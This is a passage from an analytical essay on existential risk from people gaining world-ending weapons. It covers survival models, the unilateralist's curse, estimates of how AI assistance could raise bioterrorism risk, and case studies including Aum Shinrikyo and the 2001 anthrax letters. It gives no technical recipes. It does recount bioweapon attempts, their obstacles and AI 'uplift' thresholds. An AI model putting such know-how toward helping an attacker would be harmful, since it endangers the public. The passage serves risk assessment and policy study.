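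The assumption that attempts are independent is also doubtful. Bostrom expected a first attack to encourage imitators, and propaganda or a war could push many people towards violence at once. Imitation lowers the chance of survival by adding attempts. But if the average number of attempts stays the same, clustering raises the chance of survival, because ten successful attempts in the same week do no more harm than one. Some weapons might also take a team to build. Survival would then depend on how many teams could form without anyone refusing or informing on the others, which could be far fewer than the number of people with the skills.

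Publication is a rough proxy for ability. An author can have five papers on genetic techniques without being able to make a dangerous pathogen, and some authors in a historical database have retired or died. But many capable people work in companies or military laboratories and publish little. The count also covers only people who have the skills now, and new tools could give those skills to people who have never written a paper.

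A modeller who widens the group has to estimate *P* again for the people added. Science graduates far outnumber published geneticists, but few of these graduates could make any kind of biological weapon. If a modeller counted 20 million of them as capable and left *P* at one in ten million, the median would fall to about four months, but that figure would be meaningless because *P* would no longer describe the people in *E*.

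### Differences between people and ignorance about everyone

Sotos also claims that humanity survives for less time if *P* varies around its mean than if it is the same for everyone. This is correct if the variation consists of known differences between actors. Suppose two actors each have a 20 per cent chance of using the weapon this year. The chance of surviving the year is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent. If one has a 10 per cent chance and the other 30 per cent, the average is the same, but the chance of survival is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63 per cent.

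The effect is very small at realistic values. In the most extreme case, where one of Sotos's 179,765 actors carries the entire risk and the others are harmless, the median falls by about four months, from 38.6 years to 38.2.

The effect reverses when everyone has the same *P* but nobody knows what it is. Suppose *P* is equally likely to be zero or one in five million, so that its mean is still one in ten million. If *P* is zero, civilisation is certain to survive. If it is one in five million, the chance of surviving 39 years is about 25 per cent. The overall chance is therefore about 62 per cent, compared with 50 per cent when *P* is known to be one in ten million. Over 386 years, the chance of survival is 50 per cent when *P* is uncertain and about 0.1 per cent when it is known.

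Uncertainty about *P* barely changes the risk in the first year. But it undermines the forecast that civilisation will almost certainly fall within a few centuries, because that forecast requires near-certainty that *P* is not close to zero. Our actual position is much closer to the second kind of variation than the first, since nobody knows the average chance even roughly.

### The silent universe and Cooper's remnant

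Sotos also applies his model to other civilisations. In 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked why we see no sign of intelligent life if it is common, a puzzle now called the Fermi paradox. One proposed answer is a "Great Filter", the economist Robin Hanson's term for a step that almost no civilisation gets past. Sotos suggests that biotechnology could be the filter. Half of the remaining civilisations would die out in each median lifetime, so after 80 median lifetimes about one in 10²⁴ would be left.

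Sotos's model can explain the empty sky only if every civilisation faces a similar danger. If one in a hundred had no omnicidal members, or found a reliable defence early on, about one in a hundred would survive. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) points out that even if 99 per cent of civilisations destroyed themselves, the rest could still be visible, so their destruction would do little to explain why we see none. It also finds that, once we take proper account of the scientific uncertainties, it is not at all unlikely that we are alone in the observable universe. It concludes that the paradox gives no reason for pessimism about human survival. The empty sky is therefore not evidence for Sotos's model.

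The mathematician Joshua Cooper had offered a similar solution to the paradox in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013). He argued that any species that reaches the space age will almost immediately learn to redesign its own genetic chemistry, and will destroy itself when one individual uses that knowledge to make an omnicidal pathogen. His model assumes a population of ten billion, a one in ten million chance per person per year of releasing a pathogen, and a death rate of 50 per cent per release. It gives a mean survival time of 8,000 years.

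These figures are probably consistent because the number of potential attackers falls along with the population, so each halving of the population doubles the average time until the next attack. Without that decline, ten billion people with a one in ten million chance each would release about 1,000 pathogens in the first year, and 34 successive halvings are enough to reduce ten billion people to fewer than one.

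A simple reconstruction on that basis comes close to the published figure. The first ten releases take about a year and leave some ten million people alive. Ten more take about 1,000 years and leave about 9,500. After three more, roughly 8,400 years have passed in total and about 1,200 people remain, which might be too few for the species to recover. If Cooper's 8,000 years mean something like this, civilisation ends in the first year or two, and for nearly all of the remaining time the only survivors are a tiny group still at risk of attack by one of its members.

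The reconstruction leaves out births. A group of 9,500 people would wait about 1,000 years for its next release, and growth of only 0.1 per cent a year would nearly triple its numbers in that time. The population would tend to hover around ten thousand instead of dying out. A few thousand survivors are also unlikely to keep laboratories that can design pathogens running for thousands of years. The model is more useful as a warning that "survival" can refer to a civilisation or to a species, and that the answers for the two differ by thousands of years.

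### The unilateralist's curse

The same arithmetic applies to the unilateralist's curse, in which everybody means well. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) assume that each member of a group acts only if they believe that doing so would benefit everyone. In one of their examples, a team of scientists has accidentally created an airborne form of HIV. Publishing might help people develop defences, or help someone make a weapon. Most of the team want to keep quiet, but one member disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference.

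In their model, the step has a true value *V*, which nobody knows. Each of *N* people estimates it with some random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. If *V* is negative, each person has some chance *p* of overestimating it enough to act. The chance that at least one person acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, which is Sotos's formula applied to honest mistakes instead of malice.

Suppose that *V* is −1 and that the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A person takes the harmful step if they overestimate its value by more than one standard deviation, which happens about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that somebody acts is 29 per cent with two people, about 50 per cent with four, 58 per cent with five and 97 per cent with twenty. The chance rises because the most optimistic person decides the outcome, and that person's overestimate is usually larger in a larger group.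 This happens even though nobody has become more reckless and their estimates are still correct on average.

With a billion people, even a step of value −6 has a 63 per cent chance of being taken, although only about one person in a billion would misjudge it badly enough to take it. That calculation relies on the extreme tail of a bell curve, where nobody has measured human judgement. It also assumes that errors are independent, but people learn from the same textbooks and read the same news, and shared errors make a group behave as if it were smaller.

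Bostrom and colleagues give historical cases that roughly fit the model. In 1859, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a grazier who thought a few "could do little harm", imported a dozen or two, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. In the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all of them kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out how it worked and published their findings because they believed secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too early to judge whether publication did more harm than good.

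The curse also works in reverse when any member of a group can block a proposal. The most pessimistic member then decides, and good proposals fail too often. For example, each permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto the council's resolutions.

### Remedies for the curse, and objections to them

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias towards action. They describe three ways to do this.

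People can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. Bostrom and colleagues hope this will resolve the disagreement, but they note that people often still disagree after a full briefing and a joint discussion. Sharing also takes time, requires the people involved to know about one another, and can give away a secret when the question is whether to reveal it.

Each person can also correct for the curse privately. The highest bidder at an auction tends to have overestimated the prize, so a careful bidder offers less than their own estimate. Similarly, someone who thinks a step is good should ask what it is probably worth, given that everyone else has decided against it. In one version of the model, a person in a group of four should act only if their estimate is above 1, instead of above zero. This reduces the chance that somebody takes a step of true value −1 from about 50 per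 cent to 9 per cent. A step of true value +1 still has a 94 per cent chance of going ahead, so the group loses little from the extra caution.

The third way is to let the group decide and to go along with its decision even when one disagrees, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". In the five-person example, a majority vote cuts the chance of the harmful step from 58 per cent to 3 per cent. Even an arbitrary rule that only the tallest person may decide cuts it to 16 per cent. Biologists did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to stop certain recombinant DNA experiments until they could discuss the safety problems together. They kept to the moratorium until a conference at Asilomar, California, produced guidelines in February 1975.

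Before a vote, someone must decide who gets to vote. If only those able to take the step can vote, the vote excludes people who thought it a bad idea and never acquired the ability, which tilts the result towards action. Bostrom and colleagues raise this problem but don't settle it.

Bostrom and colleagues also raise the most important objection: history does not clearly support conformity. Dissidents and mavericks have often done great good despite almost everyone's disapproval. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, makes this concession its main argument against the principle. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better than the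 failures. They add that past societies may have been so deferential that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence, and that scientists today are less deferential.

zachfreitasgroff (2017), in *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?*, suggests that people's tendency to go along with the group, which looks irrational in someone thinking alone, might already be about the right strength to offset the unilateralist's curse. If so, adding a deliberate principle of conformity would make people too cautious. Nobody has measured whether the tendency's effect is the same size as the curse's.

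In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Stuart Armstrong accepts the mathematics but argues that institutions often deal with the problem already. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because the later stages of testing exist to catch dangerous drugs. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare but extreme risks, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, where society has not yet built such protections. His example is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous, where scientists relied on safety reviews designed for ordinary experiments.

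Universal unilateralism would combine all three of Armstrong's conditions. A rare mistake would be fatal, and no later stage of testing could catch it. The historical objection is much weaker here, because Ellsberg could not have ended the world if he had been wrong. But the principle of conformity only works on people who care about the common good and are willing to doubt their own judgement. It would not stop someone who wanted everyone dead, and a billion well-meaning people would all have to follow it.

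### Breaking the probability into steps

Luca Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) replaces the single number *P* with a series of steps. Righetti, who works at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), wanted to know what it would mean for public safety if tests showed that an AI system could help people make biological weapons.

His model covers attacks by individuals, or groups of up to five, who act without direction from a state or terrorist organisation and try to start an epidemic with an engineered virus. He counts an outbreak as an epidemic if it causes more than 10,000 deaths within three years. The model multiplies six quantities:

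- the number of people with a given education and enough money for the equipment
- the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory
- the share who could also do it in the real world, without being caught or stopped
- the chance that such a person tries in a given year
- the chance that a release grows into an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

Righetti compares the present with a future in which AI systems pass two thresholds. A "lab coach" would enable an extra 10 per cent of science graduates in a controlled trial to make an influenza virus. An "ops coach" would help them produce a plan of attack that a panel of experts judged satisfactory. His central estimates for three groups are as follows.

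| Group | People worldwide | Could make a virus in a laboratory: now → with AI | Would try each year, per million: now → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with a laboratory-based PhD | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 0.3 → 0.3 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 0.03 → 0.06 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 0.01 → 0.02 |

On these assumptions, the yearly chance that such an attack causes an epidemic rises from 0.15 per cent (one in about 670 years) to 1.0 per cent (one in about 100 years) if nobody adds new safeguards. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. If AI also helped people discover new dangerous viruses, expected deaths could reach 50,000 a year.

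The number of people able to carry out an attack rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, while the risk rises only about sevenfold. Most of the newly capable people are not trained biologists, and Righetti thinks people without that training are less likely to try. This example shows why one can't increase *E* while holding *P* fixed.

Righetti also estimates, from case studies, surveys and other evidence, that among people willing to work on an attack for a month, 32 per cent would continue for three months, 8 per cent for a year and 4 per cent for two years. An AI system that helped only the most persistent would therefore add little to the total risk. To add a lot, it would have to make the work quick enough for the many who would otherwise give up within a few months.

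Righetti's figures allow a rough check on Sotos's. Righetti's 89,000 capable people are about half of Sotos's 179,765, which is surprisingly close given how differently the two men counted. Dividing Righetti's yearly risk of an epidemic by his number of capable people gives each person about a one in 60 million chance per year of starting one. That falls between Sotos's two values of *P*. But Sotos's *P* is the chance of ending civilisation, while Righetti expects an epidemic of this kind to kill about 2.5 million people, with a plausible range of 100,000 to ten million, which is far short of an existential catastrophe. On Righetti's inputs, Sotos's *P* looks much too high for present technology. Sotos could reply that he was describing a more advanced biotechnology, in which a single release might kill nearly everyone.

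Righetti's 90 per cent range for the present risk runs from 0.02 to 1.4 per cent a year, and his range with AI runs from 0.15 to about 13 per cent, so the two overlap. He rates the evidence as good for the number of people and the severity of epidemics, but poor for the chance of success in the laboratory, the chance that someone tries and the chance that a release spreads. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the work and made their own estimates. Their median yearly risk rose from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the reviewers had read his analysis and had no better data on the weak points than he did.

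The step-by-step model is still better than a single guess, because a critic who thinks the result is too high has to say which step is wrong. Laboratory trials could settle some of those disputes, but no trial can measure how many people would try to kill millions.

### Estimating what has never happened

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 67 published estimates of existential hazards and found no single best method. One common approach is to extrapolate from smaller events. If biological attacks become rarer by a fixed proportion as their death tolls rise, one can extend that pattern to attacks deadlier than any so far. This assumes that the pattern continues far beyond the data, but killing everyone might be a different kind of task from killing a few people.

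Righetti instead multiplies the probabilities along a chain of events. This method is clear and easy to criticise, but it can still produce very different estimates. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the chance that research on dangerous flu viruses would start a pandemic. Both used the same simple model of a laboratory infection followed by a failure of containment, but their results differed by a factor of more than ten million. Dividing *P* by that factor in Sotos's model would turn 39 years into nearly 400 million.

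Beard and colleagues recommend wider use of structured methods for collecting expert opinion, such as the Delphi technique. Experts using this technique give separate estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. This guards against one confident person dominating the result, but it can't help much if all the experts are guessing about the same unobserved quantity.

Human history is less informative than it seems, because any observer would find a record without an extinction, however great the danger had been. Beard and colleagues call this the "anthropic shadow". Even without it, a clean record would be weak evidence about a probability this small. Suppose that Sotos's 179,765 actors had all had the weapon for 20 years and nobody had used it. The chance of this outcome is 70 per cent if *P* is one in ten million and 96 per cent if *P* is one in a hundred million,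 so it would favour the lower value by odds of only about 1.4 to 1.

For humanity to have a 90 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 years with 179,765 capable actors, *P* must stay below about one in 1.7 billion a year. With eight billion actors, it must stay below one in 76 trillion. No study of human behaviour could confirm a probability that low. People living under full universal unilateralism could therefore never know that they were secure, even if they were, unless they had a defence that worked when someone attacked.

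Some comparisons don't require a value for *P*. In Sotos's model, halving the number of capable people doubles the median survival time, whether from 39 years to 78 or from 39,000 to 78,000. This holds only if the people who lose access are as dangerous, on average, as those who keep it. A licensing rule that deterred a hundred thousand careful hobbyists but missed one determined killer would greatly reduce *E* but leave the risk of a deliberate attack almost unchanged.

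## Case studies: who has wanted to kill everyone, and what stopped them

Using the models in the last section requires estimating how likely a capable person is to want everyone dead. The only direct evidence comes from people who have wanted something like that. There are few of them, most wanted something short of human extinction, and none came close to causing it.

### Who might press the button

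Torres sorts the agents who might press a doomsday button into five types: superintelligent machines, people with idiosyncratic motives, ecoterrorists, religious terrorists and rogue states. A later version of the list adds "misguided moral actors", who conclude from an ethical theory that extinction would be good. Most terrorists and states do not meet Torres's criteria of being both suicidal and omnicidal, because they want to survive or to rule.

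No superintelligent machine exists, so that type of actor has no cases. Torres's main example of idiosyncratic actors is the Columbine massacre of 1999. Eric Harris and Dylan Klebold killed 12 students and a teacher at their high school in Colorado, and then themselves. They had built 99 explosive devices, and all 488 students in the cafeteria might have died if the propane bombs had worked. Harris wrote in his journal about wanting to kill mankind. Torres thinks the pair would have pressed a button that killed everyone. That is plausible, though they planned to attack only one school.

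Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder with a grievance over zoning, wanted to destroy property more than people. In 2004 he drove a bulldozer he had armoured through his town, demolishing buildings for over two hours. He then shot himself, and nobody else died. Torres asks what such a man might do if his grudge were against civilisation.

The ecoterrorist James Lee took hostages at a Discovery Channel building near Washington in 2010. He wanted programmes about reversing civilisation and for people to stop having children. Police snipers killed him. Torres thinks Lee would probably have pressed a button that sterilised everyone. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wanted to end industrial society but not the species, so he belongs with those who might cause stagnation.

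Guy Edward Bartkus, who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in 2025, comes close to the misguided moral actor. The attack killed him and injured four others. According to Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, the FBI attributed it to "antinatalist beliefs". Antinatalists hold that having children is wrong because life will harm the children. Most antinatalists reject violence, and opposing births is very different from wanting to kill the living.

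As far as historians know, no government has ever sought human extinction. The nearest case may be Hitler's order of March 1945 to destroy Germany's own factories, bridges and power supplies as the Allies advanced. Albert Speer, his armaments minister, worked to obstruct it. He could do so because even a ruler who no longer cares whether his country survives needs other people to carry out his orders.

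Torres found no notable religious group that was willing both to die and to kill everyone, though one could still emerge. In 1997, 39 members of Heaven's Gate, an American sect, killed themselves because they believed they would board an alien spacecraft, but they attacked nobody. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect, was ready to kill on a large scale but expected its own members to survive.

Torres (2023) revises this framework in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, sorting dangerous agents by whether they want to kill a large part of humanity, destroy civilisation, trigger global violence or an apocalyptic war, or cause extinction. This is an improvement because Kaczynski wanted to end civilisation and Aum wanted a war, so counting either as omnicidal makes the wish for extinction look more common than it is.

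### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo is the best evidence of what happens when a large, rich organisation tries to build weapons of mass destruction in secret. Shoko Asahara, an acupuncturist, founded it in Tokyo in the mid-1980s as a yoga studio. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, around two dozen properties, and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia.

Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes how the sect's aims changed. Asahara first said that he and his followers could avert a coming apocalypse, then that they alone would survive it, and finally that they should hasten it. The last change seems to have followed the 1990 parliamentary election, in which the sect spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes.

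The violence had started earlier and grew gradually. When a follower accidentally drowned during a ritual in 1988, Asahara had the body secretly burned. Members then killed the dead man's best friend, who wanted to leave, and later a lawyer representing members' families, along with his wife and baby son. About a dozen people in the inner circle personally carried out the sect's crimes, after which they could hardly leave or go to the police.

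Aum Shinrikyo's members probably did not want humanity to end. Mark Juergensmeyer, a sociologist who interviewed members after the 1995 attack for his book *Terror in the Mind of God*, concluded that they expected outside powers to start a nuclear war and hoped to be among the survivors who would rebuild the world and hold power in Japan. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) argues that Asahara, the sect's leader, meant to incite the war himself. Members facing prison or execution had reason to play down their aims, and many may not have known what the leaders intended. But on both accounts the sect wanted survivors, so it fails Torres's test.

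The sect's biological programme ran, with a break, from 1990 to 1993. It had ample money and its own production sites, and its head had studied veterinary medicine and then virology. In 1990, members sprayed what they believed was botulinum toxin near two US naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities noticed nothing. One member fell into a production tank and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning. In 1993, the sect released a liquid intended as an anthrax weapon from the roof of one of its buildings. Neighbours complained about the smell, and the police took samples but didn't test them until after the subway attack two years later. It seems that no people were harmed by this release either.

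Bleek thinks the sect probably never obtained a dangerous strain of either bacterium. Even if it had, it would probably have struggled to grow the bacteria, avoid poisoning or infecting its own members, and spread the material effectively. Much of what it lacked was tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain through practice and can't easily write down. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), the main study of the programme, drew on interviews with insiders. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, said when presenting its first edition that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). He thought chemical weapons depended less on this kind of skill. Asahara explained the failures by deciding that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

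Fear of discovery also held the sect back. The sect avoided legitimate suppliers of bacteria, presumably because the police might trace an order. In 1990 the police arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The police knew nothing about the weapons, but the sect expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities.

The sect did kill people with sarin, a nerve agent. Zanders, in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, lists three releases within about a year. In the first, in March 1994, members tried to assassinate the leader of a rival religious group but contaminated only themselves. The second killed seven people in the town of Matsumoto that June. On 20 March 1995, members released sarin on the Tokyo underground, killing 13 people (12 according to Torres) and injuring more than 5,500. A month later, Timothy McVeigh killed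 168 people in Oklahoma City with a truck bomb, far more than Aum had killed after years of work on exotic weapons.

### The anthrax letters of 2001

Shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Bleek counts this and Aum's programme as the only two known non-state attempts to make and release biological weapons of this kind.

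The FBI first pursued the wrong man, Steven Hatfill, a former Army researcher who sued and received a settlement worth $5.8 million. Investigators then turned to Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had long worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, as prosecutors prepared to charge him. The US Justice Department concluded in its *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) that he had acted alone, and suggested that he had feared for his vaccine work and wanted to revive interest in it.

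No court tested that conclusion, and the case against Ivins is circumstantial. Genetic evidence linked the spores to a flask in his care, but other people had access to material from it. The National Research Council reviewed the science at the FBI's request and reported in 2011 that the scientific evidence was consistent with the flask being the source but could not settle the matter on its own. Some of Ivins's colleagues doubted that he could have prepared the spores without anyone noticing.

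If the FBI was right, the attacker had decades of practice, a legitimate reason to handle the bacterium, and no accomplices who might talk, all of which Aum lacked. He doesn't seem to have wanted mass death, though, since in some of the letters he disclosed the anthrax or advised the reader to take penicillin. Anthrax also hardly ever spreads between people, so a few infections could not grow into an epidemic. If the FBI was wrong, someone else with those skills was never caught, and we don't know why they stopped.

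### Routes from terrorism to extinction

Kallenborn and Ackerman accept, as Bostrom does, that a few people among billions will want to end the world. They take reassurance from how hard it would be to do alone. Members of a group generally have to share a motive, and few ideologies could persuade several people that humanity should die.

Kallenborn and Ackerman describe three kinds of people who might want to kill everyone. Cathartic utopians believe that a corrupt world must be destroyed before a better one can begin. Many are content to wait, but those who think they must destroy it themselves are dangerous. Extreme environmentalists want humanity, or at least civilisation, gone for the sake of the rest of nature. The Gaia Liberation Front's manifesto describes humankind as a virus, and RISE, a group started by two students in Chicago, wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth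 with a few enlightened revolutionaries. The RISE plot collapsed in 1972 when recruits went to the police. Strong negative utilitarians hold that morality is about minimising suffering, which could make ending all human life an act of kindness. Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no violent group that had explicitly adopted this view.

A group with such a motive could attack humanity directly, but Kallenborn and Ackerman think only biological weapons are plausibly within its reach. Even with a pathogen that spreads by itself, killing everyone would be very hard because of the medical response and the natural limits on disease. Terrorists could not plausibly acquire enough nuclear weapons to do it. They might try to provoke a war between nuclear states, but success would depend on political and military leaders reacting exactly as they hoped.

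Terrorists could also sabotage something that protects humanity from another danger, which Kallenborn and Ackerman call an "existential spoiler". If a large asteroid were heading for Earth, for example, someone could kill everybody by delaying the mission to deflect it. Sabotage might take only modest skills, but it would have to come at the right moment. If terrorists disrupted a climate summit, by contrast, governments could hold another one a few weeks later.

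An attack could raise the risk of extinction even if the attackers didn't intend it. After a limited biological attack, governments might restrict research they would later need against a natural pandemic. They might also neglect other dangers while pursuing terrorists, or respond with repression that provoked more attacks. At the extreme, a frightened society might accept mass surveillance that a later government used to impose permanent totalitarian rule, which some scholars count as an existential catastrophe in itself.

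Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorism is extremely unlikely to cause existential harm in the near to medium term. Their ratings of each route are preliminary judgements, not based on statistics. Direct attacks require extraordinary ability, while indirect routes require less ability but much more luck. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism’s Existential Threat* likewise stresses that every route depends on rare circumstances coming together, but still recommends vigilance. However, such circumstances may not stay rare if, as Manheim argues, civilisation is becoming more fragile.

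### How common is the wish, and how deadly are attacks?

There is no good estimate of how many people would kill everyone if they could. Torres's collections of cases are qualitative and cover people who wrote manifestos or committed crimes, so we can't use them to estimate what share of the population feels the same way.

Some surveys ask about milder wishes than killing everyone. Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues (2021), in *Some People Just Want to Watch the World Burn*, analysed large representative surveys in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States that measured a "need for chaos" by asking people how far they agreed with statements about tearing society down. Some chaos-seekers seemed to want to rebuild society, while others seemed to enjoy destruction for its own sake. But people can agree with such statements without being willing to act on them, and someone who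 wants institutions destroyed may not want to kill anybody.

Surveys are also too small to detect a very rare wish. If 10,000 randomly chosen people all said honestly that they would not end humanity, the true share who would do it could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (the 95 per cent upper limit), or 2.4 million people worldwide. In practice, a few people would say yes as a joke or by mistake, and they could easily outnumber those who meant it.

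Researchers know much more about how many people terrorist attacks kill. In *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events* (2013), Aaron Clauset and Ryan Woodard analysed 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007. Most killed only a few people, but a small number killed hundreds or more. Attacks with at least ten deaths roughly follow a power law, in which the share that kill at least *x* people is proportional to *x* to the power of −1.4. Attacks at least ten times as deadly are therefore about 25 times rarer. They estimated that a record like this had an 11 to 35 per cent chance of including an attack as deadly as 11 September, which makes that attack less improbable than it seemed.

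If we extend the same curve to eight billion deaths, only about one in three trillion of these larger attacks would kill everyone. At about 25 such attacks a year, the average wait would be over 100 billion years. This is worthless as a forecast, because the curve mostly describes bombs, guns and hijacked aircraft, and none of the attacks in its data used a weapon that kept spreading by itself. The curve also has no upper limit, so it gives a probability even to attacks that kill more people than exist.

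### Kemp's "Agents of Doom"

Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), thinks that powerful institutions are the main danger. His 2021 BBC Future essay "Agents of Doom" traced nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies to the same source, "secretive, unchecked, power" (as quoted in CSER's summary). In later remarks in the Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, he named the military-industrial complex, big technology companies and the fossil fuel industry. He blamed these threats on a few small groups, not on humanity as a whole or human nature.

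A few people already have something close to the power that universal unilateralism would give to everyone. The United States and Russia own almost 90 per cent of all nuclear warheads, and an American president can order a launch without anyone else's consent.

Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson (2020) reached a similar conclusion about biological weapons in *Who Should We Fear More*. They modelled an attack as a chain of steps, from having the idea to evading capture and reaching a global scale. More resources make each step easier. Powerful actors account for more of the risk because, although weak actors are far more numerous, powerful ones are much more likely to complete the chain. Sandberg and Nelson accept that this could change if technology made the steps considerably easier.

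Kemp's argument is a strong account of who could cause a catastrophe today, but a weaker guide to universal unilateralism, where the means to cause one would no longer be concentrated in a few institutions. The institutions he names also don't want to end the world. They accept risks for profit or security, so any catastrophe they caused would usually be what Torres calls error.

Torres now wants to combine the two approaches, and in the 2023 paper asks both who would want a catastrophe and who would be most responsible if one had happened. Torres argues that humanity has to deal with both kinds of agent. The two main cases support that. The anthrax in the letters was a strain used in US military research, and Aum bought a military helicopter from the former Soviet Union. If a lone killer ever uses a weapon able to end humanity, a government or company will probably have developed the technology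 first. Some people belong to both categories. In *Reducing Long-Term Risks from Malevolent Actors*, David Althaus and Tobias Baumann (2020) worry about cruel and power-hungry individuals who gain control of institutions, as Hitler and Stalin did.

### What past failures say about easier weapons

Aum faced so many obstacles that removing one of them would probably not have given it a working biological weapon. This is reassuring about new tools that help with a single step, but it is little evidence of safety under universal unilateralism, where technology would make every step easy.

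There may also be people who would kill on a huge scale if it were easy, but would never spend years working towards it. Pentti Linkola, a Finnish environmentalist whom Kallenborn and Ackerman quote, said he would sacrifice himself without hesitation if pressing a button would make millions of people die. He lived as a fisherman and writer and never attacked anyone. A count of past plots would miss such people, and so would give too low a value for Sotos's *P*, the yearly chance that a capable person uses the weapon.

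The known plotters are also a biased sample. They include people who attacked, published their views or were caught by the police, but mostly not those who quietly gave up, so plotters look more persistent than they are. They also look less competent, because the sample leaves out anyone careful enough to avoid detection. Kallenborn and Ackerman point out that a successful attacker might have none of the characteristics of those who failed. Aum kept trying after repeated failures, and Bleek takes this as a reason to treat a failed attack as a warning that a better one may follow.

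The risk would be lower if skilled people were less likely than others to want mass murder. This is plausible, because scientific training takes years of patience and cooperation, and a career gives people something to lose. The cases are mixed. Kaczynski had been a mathematics professor, Aum recruited scientists and a doctor, and Ivins, if he was guilty, was an expert. In Righetti's model, trained biologists are the group most likely to attempt an attack, but this doesn't show that they are more murderous, because people are more likely to try something they think they can do.

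Even if skilled people are less likely to want mass murder, this protects us only while the weapon requires skill. Harris and Klebold could not make their propane bombs work, but their incompetence would not have saved anyone if their weapon had required no skill.

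## The historical record: what happened to states when earlier weapons spread

Several weapons have spread from a few people to many. None could end civilisation, so their history can't settle whether order would survive universal unilateralism. But it shows how states have behaved when individuals and small groups gained new ways to kill, and how long the states took to respond.

The security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin wrote a long study of such periods, *Power to the People*. Its central distinction is between closed and open innovation, which she also discusses in *Technology and Strategic Surprise* (2020). Closed innovation needs rare expertise and long government programmes, so states can restrict access to the results, as they have with nuclear weapons and jet fighters. In open innovation, the public can buy a technology, adapt it and combine it with others. Cronin thinks the present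 resembles the late 19th century, when amateurs in sheds and attics produced high explosives, the radio and the aeroplane.

### Dynamite and the anarchists

Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867 and sold it for mining and construction. In Oregon, anyone could buy it for 36 cents a pound. Competitors soon copied it. *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), a set of reviews of Cronin's book, reports that as many as 125 varieties appeared. Governments hesitated to restrict something that railways and mines relied on. Armies had little use for dynamite because it was too unstable for artillery, so civilians learned to make small bombs from it before soldiers did.

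Some of those civilians were anarchists, who wanted to abolish the state and hoped that violent acts, which they called "propaganda by the deed", would inspire others to revolt. *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones* (Hammes, 2020), a review of Cronin's book, cites her finding that the vast majority of 1,291 reported bombings took place within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory. We would expect this if easy access caused the violence. However, manufacturers also had reason to build near mines and industrial cities, where many discontented workers lived, so the pattern doesn't show how much of the violence was due to dynamite itself.

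Anarchists killed few people. Between 1880 and 1914, their bombs, guns and daggers killed at least 160 people outside Russia and injured about 500, according to the historian Richard Bach Jensen's *The International Campaign Against Anarchist Terrorism, 1880–1930s* (2009). That is fewer than five deaths a year. The attacks caused alarm mainly because the victims included national leaders. Between 1894 and 1912, anarchists or former anarchists assassinated seven monarchs and heads of state or government, more than any other terrorist group, according to Jensen.

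Anarchist assassins often used old weapons, although their movement was known for dynamite. Luigi Lucheni killed Empress Elisabeth of Austria with a sharpened file in September 1898. King Umberto of Italy and US President William McKinley both died of gunshot wounds. A pistol was often more practical than dynamite.

Newspapers blamed anarchists for many attacks they had nothing to do with, and governments came to fear a worldwide conspiracy to destroy civilisation. Jensen found almost no evidence of large conspiracies. Most attackers acted alone or with a few friends.

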